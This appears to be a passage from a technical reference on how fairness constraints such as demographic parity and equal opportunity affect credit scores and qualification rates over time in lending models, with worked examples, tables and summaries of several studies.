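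If every loan the lender expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score, a lender that only maximises profit never lowers a group's mean score. This assumption is plausible because a lender can lose the whole loan in a default but earns only interest from a repayment, so it should require a higher chance of repayment than is needed for the borrower's expected score to rise. A fairness constraint can lower a group's mean score, because the lender may have to accept people on whom it expects to lose money.

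The earlier three-score example shows how. The chances of repayment are 90, 60 and 30 percent, and 50 percent of group A but only 20 percent of group B have the high score. Suppose that A makes up 80 percent of applicants and that a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns. Without a constraint, the lender accepts only people with high scores. Under demographic parity, it accepts 50 percent of each group, because it would lose more by refusing people in the much larger group A than by lending to middle-scoring people in B. Under equal opportunity, it accepts about 45 percent of B.

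If a repayment adds 10 points to a borrower's score, the effect on B's mean depends on how many points a default removes:

| Points lost in a default | No constraint | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.6 | +2.1 | +2.2 |
| 20 | +1.4 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| 30 | +1.2 | −0.3 | −0.6 |

With a 10-point penalty, both constraints help B. With a 20-point penalty, B's mean still rises, but less than it would have without the constraints. With a 30-point penalty, B's mean falls. Under demographic parity, it stays the same when the penalty is about 26 points.

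The sizes of the groups matter too. If A and B were equally large, the lender would satisfy demographic parity by accepting only 20 percent of A, and B would get the same loans as without the constraint.

Equal opportunity is the milder constraint in this example, but Liu and colleagues found settings where it lowers the disadvantaged group's mean while demographic parity raises it. Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to that group. Suppose that 30 percent of B had high scores and the rest had almost no chance of repaying. The unconstrained lender would then accept nearly all of B's qualified people but only 65 percent of A's, so equal opportunity could lead it to refuse some of B's high-scoring applicants.

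Both constraints look better if the lender underestimates B's scores, because it then starts out lending too little to B, which leaves more room for extra loans to help.

Liu and colleagues also ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, assuming that a repayment raised a score by 75 points and a default lowered it by 150. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the mean score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity had about the same effect as maximising profit. When a default cost ten times as much, neither constraint lowered the mean, because the lender was more cautious throughout. The example above shows how much can depend on the assumed point changes.

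### Lower scores but more loans

A single round can't show whether early losses persist. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) therefore simulated the same lending problem over many rounds, in which borrowers could apply again with their new scores. Srinivasan (2020) reports in *ML-fairness-gym* that a lender under equal opportunity sometimes used a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group than a profit-maximising lender did. More of that group's borrowers defaulted, and the gap in credit scores between the groups grew wider than without the constraint.

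However, the disadvantaged group also received many more loans. Srinivasan points out that the constraint looks harmful if welfare is measured by credit scores, but may look helpful if it is measured by access to loans. Neither measure is clearly right. A loan that ends in default may still have paid for a car that the borrower needed to keep a job, or it may have left them with nothing but debt.

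### How qualification rates change

A credit score is only a sign of whether someone can repay. Zhang and colleagues follow the qualification rate itself, using the lending model from the start of this reference. Let $q_t$ be the share of a group's qualified people whom the lender accepts in round $t$, and $f_t$ the share of its unqualified people. Let $T_{yd}$ be the probability that someone with qualification $y$ who receives decision $d$ is qualified in the next round. The group's qualification rate then becomes

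$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t\big[q_t T_{11} + (1-q_t)T_{10}\big] + (1-\alpha_t)\big[f_t T_{01} + (1-f_t)T_{00}\big]$$

The first term counts qualified people who stay qualified, and the second counts unqualified people who become qualified. Under a fairness constraint, each group's cut-off depends on both groups' rates, so a change in group A can affect group B.

Acceptance can help or harm people. It may improve their prospects, for example if a loan pays for training that leads to a better job. It may also weaken their motivation, for example if people who get credit easily stop working to deserve it.

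Suppose 60 percent of A and 40 percent of B are qualified, and 80 percent of qualified people and 20 percent of unqualified people pass the lender's credit check. Without a constraint, the lender accepts everyone who passes. Under demographic parity, it also accepts enough people from B who failed the check to raise B's acceptance rate to A's.

In the leg-up case, qualified people who are refused a loan stay qualified with probability 70 percent in A and 60 percent in B. Unqualified people who are refused become qualified with probability 30 percent in A and 10 percent in B. A loan raises each of these probabilities by 20 points. If the lender refused everyone in B, the group's next qualification rate would be $0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 30$ percent. Without a constraint, the lender accepts 44 percent of B, which adds $0.2 \times 44 = 8.8$ points to that rate. Under parity, it accepts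 56 percent, which adds 11.2 points.

In the weaker-motivation case, the probabilities after a refusal are 90 and 80 percent for qualified people and 50 and 30 percent for unqualified people. Each probability is 20 points lower after a loan. The table gives the difference between the groups' qualification rates, in percentage points.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
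| Leg-up, no constraint | 20.0 | 26.4 | 29.8 | 31.7 | 34.0 |
| Leg-up, parity | 20.0 | 24.0 | 25.5 | 25.9 | 25.8 |
| Weaker motivation, no constraint | 20.0 | 21.6 | 21.9 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| Weaker motivation, parity | 20.0 | 24.0 | 25.7 | 26.5 | 27.2 |

Parity raises B's long-run qualification rate from 37 to 45 percent when loans help borrowers, but lowers it from 42 to 37 percent when loans weaken their motivation. Even in the better case, parity only limits how much the gap between the groups grows, because people in B still find it harder to become or stay qualified.

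The result also depends on how the lender achieves parity. If it refused more people from A instead, the long-run difference in the leg-up case would be 27 points, almost as small as before. But B's rate would stay at 37 percent, and the difference would shrink only because A's rate fell from 71 to 64 percent.

### Equilibria and oscillation

The long-run figures in the table are equilibria, meaning rates that the update leaves unchanged. Zhang and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium exists if every $T_{yd}$ lies strictly between 0 and 1 and the lender's cut-offs change continuously with the qualification rates.

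There may be several, in which case the outcome can depend on where the groups start. To find out when there is only one, let $g_1$ be the probability that a qualified person stays qualified, averaged over the lender's decisions, and $g_0$ the probability that an unqualified person becomes qualified. At an equilibrium, as many people lose their qualification as gain it, so

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} = \frac{1-g_1}{g_0}$$

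The equilibrium is unique if the right-hand side changes slowly enough as the groups' qualification rates change. When acceptance weakens motivation, the right-hand side must change by less than one unit for each unit change in the other group's rate. In the leg-up case, it must also change by less than one unit for each unit change in the group's own rate. Both conditions hold if a loan and a refusal have similar enough effects on people.

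A process with a unique equilibrium may still never reach it. Suppose acceptance strongly weakens motivation and most of a group is qualified. The lender accepts nearly everyone, many of them stop being qualified, and the lender becomes strict. The stricter policy restores their motivation, the lender relaxes, and the cycle repeats. An auditor who looked only once could find the group doing well or badly, depending on when they looked.

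### When the constraints narrow or widen the difference

Zhang and colleagues compare the unique equilibrium under each constraint with the one that an unconstrained lender would produce:

| How the groups differ | Effect of acceptance | Effect of the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| They respond differently to decisions, but scores reflect qualification equally well | Leg-up | Both narrow the difference |
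| The same | Weaker motivation | Both widen it, or leave it unchanged |
| Unqualified people in B tend to have lower scores than those in A | Leg-up | Equal opportunity narrows it; demographic parity narrows or reverses it |
| Scores differ, but the groups would become equally qualified without a constraint | Either | Both create a difference |

The third row also requires a repaid loan to earn enough relative to the cost of a default.

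The last row is the least intuitive. If two groups have different scores and respond differently to decisions, an unconstrained lender may accept them at different rates that happen to balance those differences. A constraint changes the rates and upsets the balance. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this balance occurs only under very particular conditions, so the result is a weak argument against parity in practice.

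They checked the first three rows on random settings with bell-shaped score distributions, nine for each row. Demographic parity had a larger effect than equal opportunity, both when the constraints narrowed the difference between groups and when they widened it. In one leg-up setting, the long-run difference was 61 points without a constraint, 49 under equal opportunity and 36 under demographic parity. In one setting with weaker motivation, the differences were 18, 21 and 28. In five of the third row's nine settings, demographic parity reversed the difference, but never by more than a tenth of a point, so the groups were practically equal.

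### Simulations with credit and crime data

Zhang and colleagues then used FICO scores to simulate lending to Black and white Americans, whose initial repayment rates were 34 and 76 percent. They assumed that getting a loan improves a person's chances of being qualified later. When both groups responded to decisions in the same way, demographic parity generally led to equal repayment rates. Equal opportunity was less reliable. If refused borrowers were unlikely to stay qualified, it left a gap in repayment rates that grew as loans helped unqualified people more. When white borrowers also had better chances of becoming or staying qualified, inequality increased.

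This is encouraging for demographic parity, but the simulation leaves out the case in which parity does harm. Zhang and colleagues justify the leg-up assumption with research on group lending, where training and leadership within a borrowing group improved repayment. A bank that offers neither training nor group leadership can't count on the same effect.

Their other simulation used COMPAS records on 5,278 criminal defendants. Here, "qualified" means reoffending, and the positive decision is incarceration. The researchers tried 125 settings for each way incarceration might affect later behaviour, without any fairness constraint.

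| Assumed effect of incarceration on reoffending | Settings that oscillated |
|---|---|
| Lowers it for everyone | 29% |
| Raises it for everyone | 0% |
| Raises it among people who would not have reoffended, lowers it among those who would | 0% |
| Lowers it among people who would not have reoffended, raises it among those who would | 6% |

Lowering the cut-off, which meant incarcerating more people, raised the first figure to 36 percent. It also reduced reoffending in every stable setting in the first row, because the model assumes that incarceration works. These results show that oscillation can occur in the model, but they aren't evidence of how often it occurs in real courts or what a fairness constraint would do there.

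### Parity as a way out of a vicious circle

The case for demographic parity is strongest when acceptance helps people and refusal holds them back. In lending, for example, a group that starts behind gets fewer loans, falls further behind, and then gets even fewer. Equal opportunity may not protect such a group, because it only covers people who are already qualified.

Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic fairness*, model this with a fixed number of places that go to the people with the highest scores. If $m_t$ is a group's mean score and $a_t$ its acceptance rate, then

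$$m_{t+1} = (1-\ell)\,m_t + c\,a_t$$

where $\ell$ is the share of the score that people lose each round and $c$ is the benefit of acceptance. In the long run, the mean is $c\,a/\ell$.

In their example, a protected group of 100 people competes with another group of 200 for 50 places, with $\ell = 0.5$ and $c = 5$. If the protected group starts slightly behind, its mean falls to zero. The other group gets all 50 places, an acceptance rate of one quarter, and its mean settles at 2.5. Every decision is perfectly accurate by the model's definition, so the lender never violates equal opportunity. Under demographic parity, one sixth of each group gets a place, and both means settle at about 1.67. From then on, a single cut-off gives equal acceptance rates without correction.

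Parity changes who gets the benefit here, but it doesn't make the population as a whole better off. The average over all 300 people is 1.67 in both cases, because the number of places and the benefit of each are fixed.

The circle also requires places to be scarce. In this model, a small difference between the groups grows only if fewer than about 37 percent of people are accepted. At the example's acceptance rate of one in six, the difference grows by about 40 percent per round at first. Paaßen and colleagues say that the model isn't necessarily realistic and only shows what can happen.

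Mouzannar and colleagues allow the number of acceptances to vary, so whether the groups end up better off depends on how the lender achieves parity. They assume that the lender can see exactly who is qualified and that both groups respond to acceptance rates in the same way. The lender can either refuse qualified people from the advantaged group (under-acceptance) or accept unqualified people from the disadvantaged group (over-acceptance). A profit-maximising lender chooses over-acceptance if the advantaged group is large enough. If a bad loan costs four times what a good one earns, the advantaged group must make up at least 80 percent of the population.

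Suppose that a group's qualification rate tends towards 70 percent if it starts above 40 percent, and towards 20 percent if it starts below. Without a constraint, a group that starts at 60 percent and one that starts at 30 percent will end up at 70 and 20 percent. Mouzannar and colleagues prove that under-acceptance makes the groups equal, provided that qualified people are always at least as likely as unqualified people to be qualified in the next round. But it does so by lowering the advantaged group's rate, so both end up at 20 percent. Over-acceptance can bring both to 70 percent, but it isn't guaranteed to make them equal. In some cases it leaves the groups unequal when an unconstrained lender would have made them equal.

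So a lender that reports equal acceptance rates and a shrinking gap in qualification rates may be doing a lot of good or a lot of harm. The check has to include the qualification rates themselves as well as the gap between them.

### Assumptions behind the different results

These models disagree about parity mainly because they make different assumptions about what acceptance does to people.

| Model | Effect of acceptance | What the lender sees | Do equally placed people in both groups respond alike? | Effect of demographic parity |
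|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Depends on repayment | Score | Yes | B's mean score can rise or fall |
| Zhang and colleagues | Leg-up or weaker motivation | Score | Not necessarily | The difference can narrow, widen or reverse |
| Mouzannar and colleagues | Depends on the group's acceptance rates | Qualification | Yes | Under-acceptance leads to equality, possibly at a low level; over-acceptance may or may not lead to equality |
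| Paaßen and colleagues | Always helps the group | Score that determines success | Yes | Equality |

A lender therefore most needs to know how a loan affects the extra people it would accept under the constraint, not just how loans affect all borrowers on average. In the three-score example with a 30-point penalty, loans help B on average when the lender accepts 20 percent of the group, but the harm from the additional loans under parity outweighs the benefit of the original ones.

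It matters almost as much whether both groups respond alike. Mouzannar and colleagues assume they do, arguing that parity already presupposes groups that differ only in their current qualifications. That is a reasonable moral starting point, but it probably doesn't describe groups such as two neighbourhoods with very different access to jobs.

### Raising qualification while keeping the constraint

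A lender that must satisfy parity at every step can still choose among many fair policies. Zhang and colleagues prove that in the leg-up case, lowering both groups' cut-offs while keeping the constraint satisfied raises both qualification rates. If acceptance weakens motivation, raising both cut-offs has that effect instead. In the leg-up example above, accepting 80 percent of each group would bring the long-run qualification rates to 77 percent in A and 52 percent in B, compared with 71 and 45 percent under the original parity policy, but would hardly change the difference between the groups. As with the investment policies discussed earlier, this reduces profit at first but may not reduce total profit.

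Making the groups equally qualified can require giving up parity. In the same example, A's long-run rate can be anywhere from 50 to 83 percent, depending on how many people the lender accepts, and B's from 20 to 60 percent. The lender could bring both to 55 percent, but only by accepting 15 percent of A and 87.5 percent of B in every round. If the ranges didn't overlap, no cut-offs could make the groups equal. (The interval printed in the paper is for the ratio of unqualified to qualified people, not for the qualification rate.)

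Support for applicants avoids this conflict. Zhang and colleagues prove that increasing any of the probabilities $T_{yd}$ raises the group's equilibrium qualification rate. Suppose that a free course in managing debt made unqualified people in B 10 percentage points more likely to become qualified, whether or not they got a loan. Under parity, B's long-run rate would rise from 45 to 54 percent, and the difference between the groups would shrink from 26 to 17 points. Nobody in A would lose anything, and the lender could still satisfy the constraint at every step. The model does not include the cost of the course.

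### Targeting the outcome directly

If the lender knows how loans affect people, it can aim for a good outcome directly. Liu and colleagues propose maximising the disadvantaged group's mean score, subject to a limit on lost profit. The lender then accepts people until it reaches either the peak of the outcome curve or the profit limit. In the three-score example, it would accept 50 percent of B if a default removed 10 points, but only 20 percent if a default removed 30. Jabbari and Wang apply the same idea by limiting the difference in mean scores after lending.

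*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents ELF, an algorithm that estimates how decisions affect people from data instead of assuming the effect is known. ELF limits the probability of returning a policy that violates the chosen requirement on long-term impact. Gohar and colleagues explain that it makes its estimates by reweighting past outcomes to represent what a new policy would have produced. These estimates can be wrong when a recession changes how loans affect people.

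Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, require the average person in each group to gain the same amount of qualification over the whole process. They divide any difference in gains into three parts:

- the direct effect of the decisions on people's next qualification
- the indirect effect, which comes from decisions moving people into situations where they later gain more or less
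- the difference that would remain if the lender refused everyone

They then ask whether equal gains are compatible with "benefit fairness", under which people who would benefit equally from a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. Suppose a loan would raise qualification by 2 points for 60 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B, and would not change it for anyone else. A lender that accepts exactly the people who would benefit satisfies benefit fairness, but the average direct gain is 1.2 points in A and 0.6 in B. To equalise the gains, it would have to refuse half the people in A who would benefit. The conflict disappears if the same share of each group would benefit.

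In three simulated lending settings, Lear and Zhang's method produced more equal gains than ordinary profit maximisation and two earlier fairness methods. Adding a penalty for violating benefit fairness usually reduced profit. In one setting, the penalty also made the gains more equal, so short-term and long-term fairness don't always conflict. Training mostly reduced the direct effect and had less influence on the indirect one, which suggests the method is better at correcting immediate inequality than inequality that builds up slowly.

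Equal gains also preserve any initial difference. If group A starts 20 points ahead and both groups gain 5, A is still 20 points ahead. Lear and Zhang therefore offer a version that counts the starting difference, and in two settings it brought the groups' qualifications closer together than the other methods. Both versions use penalties with fixed weights, so neither guarantees a limit on the difference. Neither version enforces demographic parity or equal opportunity at every step.

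### People missing from the averages

A group's average can improve while many of its members get nothing. In a lending simulation in *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), roughly a quarter of the men and a fifth of the women never received a loan under an equal opportunity constraint. The constraint affected how many loans each group got but not how widely those loans were spread among its members.

Averages can also improve because people leave. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, simulates applicants who can give up after repeated unjust refusals. Without fairness constraints, some apparent improvements came from survivorship bias, because the remaining applicants looked better once others had dropped out. If half of a group scores 600 and half scores 700, its applicants' mean score rises from 650 to 700 when everyone with the lower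 score stops applying, but nobody is better off. A lender that checks only its current applicants would report this as progress. Valdrighi and colleagues showed that groups can also have unequal qualification rates when their borrowers repay at equal rates, so a lender that checks only its borrowers can miss the difference.

Field data on these questions is scarce. Mouzannar and colleagues point to American education, where 13 percent of men and 8 percent of women aged 25 and over had a bachelor's degree in 1967, compared with 32 and 33 percent in 2015. The removal of quotas and a 1972 law against sex discrimination in education may have contributed, but so may many other changes in women's lives, and the law didn't require equal admission rates. Lear and Zhang cite a 2007 study by Holzer that found that affirmative action in hiring benefited minority and low-income communities. This evidence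 is more relevant, although affirmative action covers many practices besides equal acceptance rates.

Zhang and colleagues say they simulated the dynamics because they lacked datasets that follow people over time, and that the probabilities $T_{yd}$ can be extremely hard to measure. A lender could estimate some of them by comparing applicants just above its cut-off with those just below, who are similar but did not get loans. It would need to follow both groups for several years, including people who borrowed elsewhere or stopped applying. The comparison would be most informative if the lender had recently lowered its cut-off, since the people it newly accepted are the ones a parity constraint would affect.
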